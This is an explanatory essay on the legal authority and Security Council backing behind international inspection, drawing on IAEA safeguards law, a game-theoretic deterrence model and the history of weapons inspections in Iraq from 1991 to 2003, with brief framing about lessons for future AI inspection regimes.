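# Legal Authority and Security Council Enforcement in International Nuclear and AI Inspection

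## What an inspectorate needs in order to work

An international inspectorate is a standing body whose staff check on site whether states or companies keep agreed rules. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which was founded in 1957 and inspects civilian nuclear activity for signs that a government is diverting it to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does comparable work on chemicals. Proposals for governing advanced AI commonly include an institution that would monitor compliance in a similar way. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines both bodies and three other security agreements for lessons about AI.

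Whether an inspectorate works depends partly on its mandate, the legal text that sets out what inspectors may demand, where, from whom and how quickly. It also depends on what happens after someone refuses a demand.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, drew up a list of what inspectors need in October 2002, when they were preparing to return to Iraq after four years away. He published it in the Washington Post, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reprinted the essay in full. Success, he wrote, would depend on five "interrelated prerequisites":

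1. Full and explicit authority to inspect, which meant immediate access to any location in Iraq, presidential sites included, and workable arrangements for transport and communications.
2. Ready access to information, from interviews with Iraqi personnel free of intimidation to aerial monitoring and whatever other governments knew.
3. Unified and robust support from the UN Security Council, with the resolve to deal promptly with any non-compliance.
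4. Integrity and objectivity, free of outside interference, so that all parties would accept the conclusions.
5. Active cooperation by Iraq. Opening doors on request would not be enough; ElBaradei wanted the government to volunteer, for example, a full and final declaration of its weapons-related equipment.

He gave the same list to the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, that month. Straw replied that Iraq would not comply without a credible threat of force (IAEA, *Inspections Focus of Director General's Talks in London*, 2002). In a speech three weeks later, ElBaradei described the Council's resolve as both the best support inspectors could have and the best deterrent (*IAEA Director General Mohamed El Baradei on the Non-Proliferation Regime and Iraq*, 2002).

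ElBaradei did not rank his five requirements. The stronger claim tested here is that the first and third, legal authority and Security Council support, are preconditions for the rest. There is a fair case for it. Few governments give inspectors access to files and staff if the inspectors have no right to ask for it, and a government with something to hide will probably cooperate only as far as it fears the consequences of refusing.

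Legal authority and Security Council support may not be enough to protect an inspectorate's integrity. Inspectors could have full legal rights and a united Council behind them and still lose their credibility, perhaps because a powerful backer pressures them. A government that wants to prove its compliance can also choose to cooperate, so inspectors with very few powers might be enough. Only actual cases can settle how much authority and support matter. The details to compare are what the inspectors were entitled to demand, which great powers supported them, and whether limited or voluntary access became broader.

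### From the Statute to the Security Council

The legal authority for nuclear inspection starts with the IAEA Statute of 1956. Article III allows the Agency to run safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection it uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. It may apply them to anything it has supplied, and to other activities when the states concerned ask. Article XII gives inspectors broad rights of access, at all times, to all places and data and to any person whose job involves the safeguarded items.

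The Statute's inspection rights apply only to the extent relevant to a particular project or arrangement. Without that limit, they would resemble the authority ElBaradei wanted in Iraq. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) explains that these provisions are "non-self-executing", meaning they have legal effect only through a specific agreement with a specific state, so the Statute alone does not give an inspector the right to enter a country.

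States sign such agreements because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Article III requires each party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards to prevent the diversion of nuclear energy from peaceful uses to weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises have no such duty.

A state meets the duty by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on INFCIRC/153, an IAEA model text. The agreement places all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards. The state keeps accounts of the material, and inspectors check them with their own measurements. The stated objective is to detect the diversion of significant quantities in good time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

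The model text makes many concessions to the host state. The government must consent to the inspectors the Agency proposes, though the Agency can refer repeated refusals to its governing board. Inspectors must not unduly interfere with the running of facilities. If routine work does not provide enough information, the Agency may request a special inspection. States may also sign an Additional Protocol, which gives the Agency more information and access to more places. ElBaradei said in his November speech that without a safeguards agreement the Agency can verify nothing, and that without a protocol its right of access was essentially what it had been before the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

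If inspectors find something wrong, they report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states. The Board decides by a majority of members present and voting, and no member has a veto. At this stage the process moves from technical work to politics. In *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a July 2025 commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute, Darya Dolzikova distinguishes the experts in the Agency's secretariat, who do the monitoring and analysis, from the government representatives who sit on the Board and vote.

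What they vote on is surprisingly loose. Carlson points out that neither "diversion" nor "non-compliance" has an accepted definition. He reads non-compliance as a material breach, serious enough to deserve the Security Council's attention, and there are two legal routes to reporting one:

- **A finding of non-compliance.** Under Article XII.C of the Statute, the Board must call on the state to put matters right at once, and must report the non-compliance to all member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly. This report is the referral.
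- **A finding that the Agency cannot verify.** Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, the Board may make the same report if the Agency is unable to verify that there has been no diversion.

The drafters wanted the second route because proof of diversion would be rare. Inspectors are much more likely to discover that material is missing, or to find traces of work that nobody can explain, than to find a finished bomb, which is why the model agreement also covers diversion "for purposes unknown". Before it acts, the Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Carlson takes the standard of proof to be the balance of probabilities, as is usual in international fact-finding, so the Board cannot infer a guilty purpose merely because the purpose is unknown. The IAEA's inability to verify need not be anyone's fault, since its own account of its safeguards gives "technical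 or other circumstances" as a possible reason.

Under paragraph 18 of the model agreement, the Board can demand that a state take any step that is essential and urgent for verification. On Carlson's reading, a state that ignores such a demand, or blocks a special inspection, has committed a material breach, and the Board does not have to show that hidden material exists. This is about as strong as a legal right of entry can be when inspectors cannot force their way in.

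How much freedom the Board has to withhold a finding is open to argument. Carlson holds that the "may" in paragraph 19 was meant to let the Board report on strong suspicion, not to let it withhold a finding it had made. His evidence is a 1984 review of the negotiations. American participants wrote it and experts from other countries checked it, so it is a serious source but not a neutral one, and the official records are not available to check it against.

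In practice the Board has used its discretion earlier, when deciding whether a breach amounts to non-compliance. South Korea in 2004 and Egypt between 2005 and 2008 had both failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board considered the breaches very serious but did not find non-compliance in either case. Carlson sees poor training, weak regulators and a poor safeguards culture in both countries. That is a plausible innocent explanation, but it means the same kind of omission may or may not be reported to the Security Council. By 2022 the IAEA had reported six states to the Council: Iraq in 1991, Romania in 1992, North Korea in 1993, Libya in 2004, Iran in 2006 and Syria in 2011.

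Article XII.C also contains no deadline. The Saudi Gazette reported that the Board's June 2025 resolution on Iran combined both grounds, non-compliance and inability to verify. A referral was still a possibility when Dolzikova wrote her RUSI commentary the following month.

Once a report reaches the Security Council, the United Nations Charter governs what can follow. Under Chapter VII, the Council first determines whether there is a threat to the peace (Article 39). It can then call for provisional measures (Article 40) or order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications or breaking off diplomatic relations (Article 41). If it considers those inadequate, it can turn to blockade or other military action (Article 42). UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions (Article 25). The Council can also use these powers to expand the inspectors' own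 rights, as it did for Iraq, so it may supply ElBaradei's first prerequisite as well as his third.

A referral puts the matter before the Security Council but does not oblige it to act. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but it has no such rule for votes on enforcement measures under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto measures against itself as well as against a friendly state.

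After the Security Council adopts a resolution, governments still have to carry it out. Wasil and colleagues note that each member state has to implement sanctions through its own national system. The Council also relies on governments for military force. According to *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a United Nations guide to Council practice, the UN has no armed forces at its disposal, so the Council authorises peacekeeping operations, coalitions or regional organisations to use force.

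One response to this uncertainty is to settle the consequences in advance. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) supports a standing, legally binding Chapter VII resolution, not aimed at any particular state, so that the Council would respond consistently to future non-compliance. This approach is attractive because governments would vote before they knew whose ally would be affected. However, the permanent members would have to give up some of the discretion that the veto exists to protect.

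### What the Agency can do by itself

The IAEA can impose penalties of its own. If a state fails to correct its non-compliance within a reasonable time, the Board can curtail or suspend assistance from the Agency or another member, and can call for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, in which all members sit, can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights and privileges by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation.

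These measures come from an organisation whose founders expected it to be a large supplier of nuclear materials, and they would hurt a state that depended on such supplies. A state with its own mines, its own engineers and a secret enrichment plant loses rather little. Suspension from membership is an odd threat too, because a member may leave the Agency of its own accord by giving notice. (Leaving does not release it from safeguards, since a comprehensive agreement stays in force for as long as the state remains in the NPT.)

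The Agency has no other enforcement powers. It cannot impose general trade sanctions, and its inspectors cannot force their way into a building. Dolzikova writes in the RUSI commentary that the IAEA has neither the mandate nor the capacity to guarantee or physically enforce compliance. It can only report what it has found, or that it was unable to look.

### Why detection and punishment multiply

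A little algebra shows how much this division of labour matters. Suppose a government is deciding whether to break the rules. It gains G if it breaks them and escapes punishment, loses L if it is punished, and gets zero if it complies. Let p be the probability that inspectors detect a violation, and q the probability that punishment follows detection.

Punishment requires both, so it arrives with probability pq. In every other case the violator keeps its gain, including the case in which inspectors catch it and nobody acts. The expected return from cheating is therefore

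(1 − pq) × G − pq × L

and cheating does not pay when this is less than zero. Rearranged, the condition is

pq > G / (G + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for arms control treaties, but assumes that detection always brings punishment, so q equals 1 and the condition is p > G / (G + L). That assumption is reasonable for another of his examples, a bus company fining passengers without tickets, but it is in doubt for a Security Council where any of five members can veto punishment.

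Some invented numbers help. Let G be 10 and L be 30. The threshold is 10/40, or 0.25.

| Detection (p) | Punishment after detection (q) | pq | Average return from cheating | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | +2.8 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −2.0 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | +2.0 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | −0.8 | Yes |

Inspectors who detect 90% of violations fail to deter if the Council acts on only 20% of what they find, while inspectors who detect 50% succeed if it acts on 60%. When q, the chance that the Council acts on a detected violation, is below 0.25, even certain detection fails because pq can't exceed q. Spending on better inspectors is then largely wasted. With q at 0.2, raising detection from 90% to 100% adds only 0.02 to pq, whereas raising q to 0.3 at 90% detection adds 0.09 and brings pq above the 0.25 threshold.

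Likewise, even a perfectly resolute Council cannot deter anyone if a narrow mandate lets inspectors detect fewer than a quarter of violations. If we read legal authority as the main thing that raises p, and Council support as the main thing that raises q, the arithmetic supports a weaker form of the claim that both are preconditions. Both p and q have to exceed G / (G + L), but neither has to be close to 1, as the second row of the table shows.

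A heavier penalty can make up for a lower chance of being penalized. In the first row, cheating would stop being worthwhile if L rose from 30 to about 46. Cheating is harder to deter when the gain from it is larger. A government that thinks a bomb will keep it in power might put G at 90, which raises the threshold to 0.75 if L is still 30.

The model belongs to inspection games, a branch of game theory that *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces to the arms control problems of the 1960s. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) credits the first work to Dresher and Kuhn. In Dresher's game, an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, against an opponent who can count the visits and will cheat in at most one period. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends this to opponents who cheat repeatedly, for instance by diverting a little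 nuclear material at a time until they have enough for a bomb, which brings the largest reward.

Most of that literature is about how to use scarce inspectors well, which is a question about p. In his foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), Akira Okada points out that the best timing of inspections can depend on technical quantities alone, but whether inspections deter anyone also depends on "political parameters". Nobody can measure these, so G, L and q are guesses. Deterrence depends on the guesses of the government considering cheating, which may be badly wrong about the Council.

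The inequality leaves out time. Detecting a violation after the bomb exists is of little use, so *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to serve its purpose. A Council that takes years to respond has the same problem. The inequality also treats p and q as independent, but a government that expects no punishment has less reason to let inspectors in, so a low q lowers p. Clear evidence from inspectors may also make a divided Council somewhat easier to unite.

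Inspectors can also wrongly accuse a compliant government. Avenhaus adds a false-alarm probability α and a harm f to the state from each false alarm. In the notation used here, the threshold becomes (G + αf) / (G + L). If α is 0.2 and f is 15, it rises from 0.25 to 0.325, and the conditions in the second row of the table no longer deter cheating. ElBaradei's fourth prerequisite therefore matters independently of the others, because biased or careless inspection makes compliance less worthwhile, and neither a broad mandate nor a united Council fixes that.

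Avenhaus also finds that it helps if the inspector can commit to its procedures in advance. In his model, when false alarms are possible and the inspector simply chooses whether to verify, there is no equilibrium in which the state always behaves legally. Legal behaviour becomes an equilibrium if the inspector always verifies and credibly announces beforehand how sensitive its tests will be. A published mandate with a regular schedule of inspections arguably provides some of this commitment.

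Punishment can also come from outside the Council. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak facility in 1981 although it was under IAEA safeguards, and Israel and the United States struck safeguarded Iranian sites in 2025. Israel cited its own intelligence to justify the 2025 strikes. In principle, fear of such an attack could deter a violator when the Council is deadlocked. But attacks on inspected facilities also make it riskier to accept inspection, and Dolzikova worries in the RUSI commentary that other states will conclude that transparency only helps their enemies choose targets.

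Avenhaus reports that officials and political scientists have often criticised game theorists for assuming that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. He replies that one cannot show compliance to be the best choice without working out what cheating would bring. He is right, but plenty of states probably have no use for a nuclear weapon, so for them G is zero or less and the threshold disappears. Inspection then lets a government prove its good faith to neighbours who might otherwise doubt it, and a modest mandate without Security Council backing may be enough for that.

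## Iraq, 1991–2003: inspections ordered by the Security Council

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and put its declared nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. It then built a secret weapons programme that the IAEA did not detect.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, twice a year. Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store there. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by a member of the Agency's post-war team, these occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Dimitri Perricos, who led the first post-war inspection, said that Iraq had done most of its secret development in a part of Tuwaitha that safeguards inspectors had never visited (quoted by the Washington Institute).

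The inspectors had properly accounted for the nuclear material Iraq declared, and after the war the IAEA located all of the safeguarded reactor fuel, including the highly enriched uranium. But the inspectors counted only declared material at declared sites, and Iraq had put its weapons work elsewhere.

In *Statement by IAEA Director General Hans Blix on IAEA Inspections in Iraq*, given to the US Senate in October 1991, Blix said the Agency already had the right to request special inspections. It had never used that right to look at an undeclared location because it had never had information pointing to one. The Agency had 200 inspectors for almost 1,000 installations. It also tried to treat all states alike, which meant visiting any research reactor twice a year. Blix regretted this and thought more frequent visits might have deterred Iraq.

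He would not call it a failure of the system, though. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*, he argued that nobody could expect his inspectors to find something American intelligence had also missed. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, however, Robert Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who became a deputy leader of the IAEA's team in Iraq, writes that the United States had extensive intelligence on the programme. It bombed a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim on the third night of the war because it suspected nuclear work there. The plant turned out to be a major undeclared producer of uranium concentrate that the IAEA knew nothing about. Both men may be partly right, since the United States knew about some sites and learned of others only after the war.

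The IAEA has since claimed that broader access rights would have stopped Iraq from hiding most of this work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is believable for buildings next to those inspectors were visiting, but less so for a fertiliser plant near the Syrian border, because someone would first have had to suspect the plant.

Blix told the senators that inspectors needed information from other governments, free access to suspected sites, and enforcement by the Security Council when a state refused. ElBaradei's five prerequisites of 2002 largely overlap with these. The inspectors in Iraq had all three things Blix listed, at least for a few years.

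### Powers imposed on a defeated state

The UN Security Council's Resolution 687 (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council gave Iraq fifteen days to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had to accept immediate inspection of the sites it declared and any others the inspectors designated, and to surrender all prohibited items for destruction or removal. The IAEA handled the nuclear work. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest and chose the additional sites.

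Iraq was already under sanctions, and the resolution kept the ban on its exports, chiefly oil, in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to prolong the ban, whereas a veto normally shields a violator from penalties. The weakness of this arrangement was that Iraq could not be sure compliance would ever bring relief.

An exchange of letters with the UN Secretary-General set out the inspectors' rights in detail. The Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq A New Approach* (2002), a collection of papers by former inspectors and other specialists, lists them: free movement, interviews, copies of any relevant document, samples of any kind, surveillance from the air and on the ground, and monitoring equipment wherever inspectors wanted it. Iraq could send an observer to interviews and on flights, but it had no say over who the inspectors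 were or how long they stayed.

The Council amended and repaired this mandate for the next eleven years.

| Resolution | Date | For–against–abstaining | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 687 | April 1991 | 12–1–2 | Orders disarmament and inspection; ties the end of the export ban to compliance |
| 707 | August 1991 | 15–0–0 | Demands full disclosure, unrestricted access and inspection flights; halts nearly all nuclear activity |
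| 715 | October 1991 | 15–0–0 | Approves plans for long-term monitoring |
| 1051 | March 1996 | 15–0–0 | Makes Iraq and its suppliers report trade in goods with both civilian and weapons uses |
| 1194 | September 1998 | 15–0–0 | Condemns Iraq for suspending cooperation; stops the regular reviews of sanctions |
| 1284 | December 1999 | 11–0–4 | Replaces UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC; offers to suspend sanctions |
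| 1441 | November 2002 | 15–0–0 | Gives Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and strengthens inspection rights |

Resolution 715 also confirmed that UNSCOM could keep designating new locations for inspection and overflights, so inspectors were not limited to a fixed list of sites during long-term monitoring.

In practice the inspectors' rights were a little less sweeping. They drove themselves and did not have to announce a destination, but Iraqis followed them by car and radioed ahead. The two sides took years to agree on helicopters, and even then the crews had to file flight plans, which ruled out surprise. Kelley also thinks inspectors were right to hold back in some cases. In 1992 informants claimed that Iraq had buried enriched uranium in graveyards. The claim did not fit the technical evidence, and digging up graves would have caused an uproar, but critics later called the inspectors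 timid for not doing it.

Iraq challenged the mandate almost immediately. In June 1991 inspectors went to a military camp to look for the large magnets used in calutrons, machines that enrich uranium electromagnetically. Guards refused them entry. When Iraq let them in three days later, after protests at the highest level, the equipment was gone. Intelligence reports traced it to a second camp, and this time the team arrived without warning. While inspectors again argued for entry at the gate, two of their colleagues climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment.

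Within days Iraq declared three enrichment methods and, according to Thorne, revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. The inspectors had the same legal right of entry at both camps, but current intelligence and surprise made the difference at the second.

### The car park

Three months later, in late September, a team of 44 inspectors led by David Kay, an American political scientist, searched for documents in two Baghdad buildings that intelligence had linked to the weapons project. Iraqi officials took back some of the documents from the first search. At the second building the inspectors refused to hand anything over, and Iraqi soldiers held them in the car park for four days.

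The law supported the inspectors' position. During the standoff, the Council's president stated that UNSCOM was the sole judge of which documents and sites were subject to inspection. The Council also received a letter that it treated as Iraq's unconditional acceptance of Resolution 707, but Iraq still did not let the team go. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq released the team after the president issued a further statement threatening enforcement by members of the Council.

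The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors* reports that President Bush had made clear he was losing patience, and that the foreign ministers of all five permanent members issued a joint condemnation on the day the siege ended. Iraq also won two concessions: Kay signed an agreement to inventory what he had taken, and the team promised copies of the documents. These probably helped Iraq to back down, though it is hard to imagine the inspectors keeping the originals without the threat.

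The inspectors left with 25,000 pages, 19 hours of videotape and more than 700 rolls of film. One progress report showed that Iraq had been developing an initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction, for an implosion bomb. Payrolls and organisation charts showed how large the programme was. In October Iraq acknowledged that it had researched nuclear weapons.

The episode also did some damage. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said during the siege that the documents were "for CIA purposes", and US spokesmen dismissed this as nonsense, as the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. A few days later the UN admitted that inspectors had spent the first two days of the siege briefing the State Department on the documents by satellite telephone. UN officials in New York stopped the calls when they found out. Kay denied any link to the CIA, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Concedes Inspectors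 Relayed Iraqi Nuclear Data to Washington* (1991) counted 27 Americans among the 44 inspectors. (Kelley puts the American share in these raids at about 90%, which looks too high.)

### What the inspectors found and destroyed

By October 1997 the IAEA had carried out 30 inspection campaigns and about 500 site inspections in Iraq. Garry Dillon, who then led its Iraq team, summarises the results in the Carnegie Endowment collection. Iraq had been commissioning a plant to produce 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by the calutron method, had tested a working centrifuge, and had started to equip a factory to make bombs. In the second half of 1990 it had also begun a crash programme to extract enough enriched uranium for one weapon from its safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors who came every six months would have been unlikely to detect this in time.

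Iraq had not made a bomb, and its own processes had produced no more than a few grams of weapons-usable material. The IAEA supervised the destruction of more than 50,000 square metres of factory floor and about 2,000 weapons-related items, and had all weapons-usable material removed from the country. Dillon says that by December 1998 there was no sign that Iraq retained any physical capability to produce such material in useful amounts.

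UNSCOM had a harder job, since chemical and biological weapons are easier to hide than enrichment plants. It was a small organisation, with about 50 headquarters staff, another 50 in the field and a budget of roughly $30 million a year, and it relied on governments to lend it people and equipment. It sent more than 250 teams to Iraq between 1991 and 1998. Under its pressure Iraq:

- added about 30,000 filled and unfilled munitions to its chemical declarations, and admitted to work on the nerve agent VX
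- declared more than 80 Scud missiles and at least 45 chemical and biological warheads for them
- admitted to a biological weapons programme that had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, after years of denying that it existed.

The IAEA and UNSCOM both relied on more than legal authority. Kelley thinks the IAEA's team would almost certainly have missed the enrichment facilities without satellite imagery and outside experts. More than 30 governments gave UNSCOM intelligence, though fewer than five did so regularly. The inspectors were also lucky that Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq responded by releasing many documents it had withheld.

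After nearly eight years, UNSCOM still regarded Iraq's missile, chemical and biological declarations as incomplete, partly because Iraq had secretly destroyed some weapons and kept no records. Inspectors could not tell a missing weapon from one that had been destroyed. They sometimes made this worse by destroying things too quickly. For example, when the IAEA's team asked about the purpose of a building it had blown up, the Iraqis replied that the team must have known the purpose to have destroyed it.

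### The Council divides

Iraq's relations with the IAEA were fairly good from 1995 to 1998. Kelley describes Iraq's monitoring directorate and the IAEA team as allies of a sort, since each owed its existence to the other. UNSCOM's search for hidden weapons and documents went less smoothly. In March 1996 a team waited 18 hours to enter a building that Iraq described as its Irrigation Ministry. Three days later it waited 11 hours outside a Presidential Guard site (the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Views Iraqi Site After 2nd Standoff in 4 Days*). The inspectors found nothing in the ministry, but the delay there was long enough for Iraq to have removed documents.

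UNSCOM agreed to special procedures for sites that Iraq called sensitive, and in February 1998 Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a separate arrangement for eight presidential sites, where diplomats would accompany the inspectors. The Security Council endorsed this arrangement in Resolution 1154 and threatened the "severest consequences" for violations, according to the texts in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*. Inspectors had started with nearly unlimited access in Iraq, but negotiations reduced it. They found no weapons at the presidential sites.

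By October 1997 the permanent members no longer agreed on what the inspections were for. That month China, France and Russia abstained when the Council threatened travel bans on Iraqi officials who obstructed inspectors. Within a week Iraq ordered the American inspectors to leave.

Sanctions were a large part of the dispute. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* estimated that Iraq had given up more than $120 billion in oil income by refusing to comply, and took this as a measure of how much Saddam valued his weapons. In hindsight that looks wrong, because Iraq kept losing the money long after most of the weapons were gone. Kelley attributes at least some of the delay to the United States. He writes that, as late as 2003, it kept pressing the IAEA team to say publicly that there were "unsettled issues", choosing minor ones that were unlikely to be resolved. If he is right, the United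 States had an interest in the inspections never finishing, even though it was one of their main backers.

In 1996 UNSCOM began using listening equipment inside Iraq. Rolf Ekeus, its chairman at the time, defends this in the Carnegie Endowment collection as support for inspections, saying there were reasonable grounds to suspect that Iraq was moving material to avoid them. Kelley says that UNSCOM let certain missile inspectors plant sensing devices unrelated to its mandate, which damaged its reputation beyond repair. Ekeus has reason to defend UNSCOM, and Kelley the IAEA's team. Both accounts could be true if equipment installed to detect Iraqi concealment also collected other intelligence that Washington wanted. Press reports in January 1999 alleged this, and they made Iraq's old accusation of espionage much harder to dismiss.

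Iraq suspended cooperation in August 1998 and stopped working with UNSCOM altogether at the end of October. It backed down in November under the threat of air strikes, but on 15 December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. He withdrew his staff the next day, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing without a new Council vote. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors back. Kelley's statement that the bombing led Iraq to throw them out is mistaken, since they had already left.

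In the earlier model's terms, two permanent members had raised q, the chance of punishment, but p, the chance of detection, had fallen to almost nothing. They punished Iraq without the backing of a united Council, and this ended the inspections that the punishment was meant to support.

A year later Resolution 1284 created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). In response to the spying affair, its staff were employed by the UN instead of being on loan from governments. The Washington Institute saw a "lower ambition" in the resolution than in 1991. China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained. Iraq could see that three of the five permanent members had not voted for the new commission, and it kept the inspectors out for almost three more years. It did let the IAEA check its declared uranium once a year under the ordinary safeguards agreement. Inspections under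 this weaker mandate continued while those ordered by the Council were blocked, but they covered only material the inspectors already knew about.

### Inspections backed by an army

In August 2002, with the United States openly considering an invasion, the Carnegie Endowment collection proposed a middle course. Jessica Mathews, the Endowment's president, called it coercive inspection. The Council would create a multinational Inspections Implementation Force strong enough to get inspectors into any site at once. Charles Boyd, a retired US Air Force general, sketched the details:

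1. The civilian head of the inspectors would choose the sites and decide whether troops should come along.
2. The force's commander would close the surrounding area to Iraqi aircraft and troops, with minimal notice, and attack any that broke the ban.
3. Armoured and air-mobile brigades would wait in neighbouring countries, with enough equipment in place to become an invasion force if Iraq obstructed the inspectors.
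4. The United States would promise not to invade as long as the inspections were working.

Mathews considered the promise critical. If Iraq expected an attack whatever it did, she wrote, it would have no reason to comply and would need any weapons it had.

The earlier model gives the same result. When false alarms are possible, deterrence requires pq > (G + αf) / (G + L), where α is the chance that an innocent state suffers harm f. If a state is certain to suffer the full penalty even when it complies, α is 1 and f equals L, so the right-hand side becomes (G + L) / (G + L), or 1. Since pq cannot exceed 1, inspections cannot deter that state, no matter how good the inspectors are or how reliably the Council acts.

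The proposed force would have been mostly American and ready to invade, so it would have looked a lot like a force that intended to. The proposal also assumed that Iraq's weapons programmes were continuing, which turned out to be false. After four years without inspectors, even a group that included several former inspectors had no good way to check.

Resolution 1441, which the Council adopted unanimously in November 2002, took up only part of the idea, without an inspection force or an American promise. It declared Iraq in material breach of its obligations and demanded a new declaration within 30 days. It gave inspectors "immediate, unimpeded, unconditional, and unrestricted" access, which overrode the special rules for presidential sites. They could also interview Iraqis in private or abroad. The Council warned of "serious consequences" if Iraq failed to comply, but the threat came from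 US troops gathering in the Gulf, whom the Council did not control.

### The return, November 2002 to March 2003

Inspections began again on 27 November. In less than four months UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, or six to seven a day. ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that the IAEA had made 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 new sites. Its 30 campaigns between 1991 and 1997 had included about 500 inspections.

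Iraq gave inspectors prompt access to sites but was slower to volunteer information. Its declaration in December 2002 had about 12,000 pages, and Blix, who now headed UNMOVIC, found very little new evidence in it. Cooperation improved as war came closer. When UNMOVIC ruled that the Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres, Iraq began crushing the missiles under supervision, and it had destroyed about 70 by the time the inspectors left.

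The nuclear inspectors could test specific American claims. The United States had said that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for centrifuges. A Baghdad trading company opened its files, which showed that the tubes' specifications exactly matched those of an Italian rocket. At other companies, a French-led team copied entire hard drives and left a sealed duplicate with the Iraqis so that neither side could accuse the other of tampering. Magnets that had alarmed the press were for loudspeakers. Kelley reports that the searches found no nuclear-related transactions. ElBaradei also told the Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

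By March, the IAEA had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but UNMOVIC could not give the same assurance about chemical and biological weapons. In *The Importance of Inspections* (2004), Blix recalls that he had grown increasingly sceptical of American and British claims but could not rule out that unaccounted-for weapons still existed. He ruled this out only at the end of May, after the occupying powers had questioned large numbers of Iraqis, offered rewards and found nothing.

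The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led search that followed, found no stockpiles, only some old chemical munitions from before 1991. It confirmed virtually all of the IAEA team's findings. It also concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, which explains many of the gaps UNSCOM could never close. After years of lying about its past weapons, Iraq had told the truth about what remained, but it had destroyed much of the evidence that could have proved this.

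### Did pressure and inspection work?

In his 2004 account, Blix argues that Saddam stayed "in his box" and disarmed because inspectors were in Iraq during the 1990s while foreign governments applied sanctions, diplomacy and the threat of force. ElBaradei took a similar view before the 2003 war, when he told the Security Council that a few more months of inspection would be a worthwhile investment in peace.

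The inspectors found and dismantled a nuclear programme that the bombing of 1991 had damaged but not destroyed, and in 2003 their assessment was more accurate than those of the governments criticising them. It is harder to tell how much inspection did to keep Iraq from rebuilding. Iraq had no weapons inspectors between December 1998 and November 2002, and it still did not rebuild anything of significance. Sanctions and the earlier destruction of its facilities were apparently enough to prevent it for those four years, though they may not have been enough for much longer, since the Iraq Survey Group believed that Saddam meant to resume work once sanctions ended. Without inspectors, however, other governments knew less about Iraq's activities and grew more suspicious, and by 2002 American analysts were repeating claims that inspectors had settled a decade before.

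The sceptics' first point is that Iraq readmitted inspectors only because it was threatened with invasion. It agreed to do so on 16 September 2002, four days after President George W. Bush challenged the UN to act, and Kelley says that full cooperation was its only hope of avoiding war. Credible threats of force also preceded Iraq's reversals in the car park in 1991 and in November 1998, and Iraq never reversed an outright refusal without one. Lesser cooperation had other causes, such as Kamel's defection in 1995. The effect of the threats also depended on who was behind them. In 1991 all five permanent members backed the threat and inspections continued for years, whereas in 1998 only two carried it out and inspections stopped.

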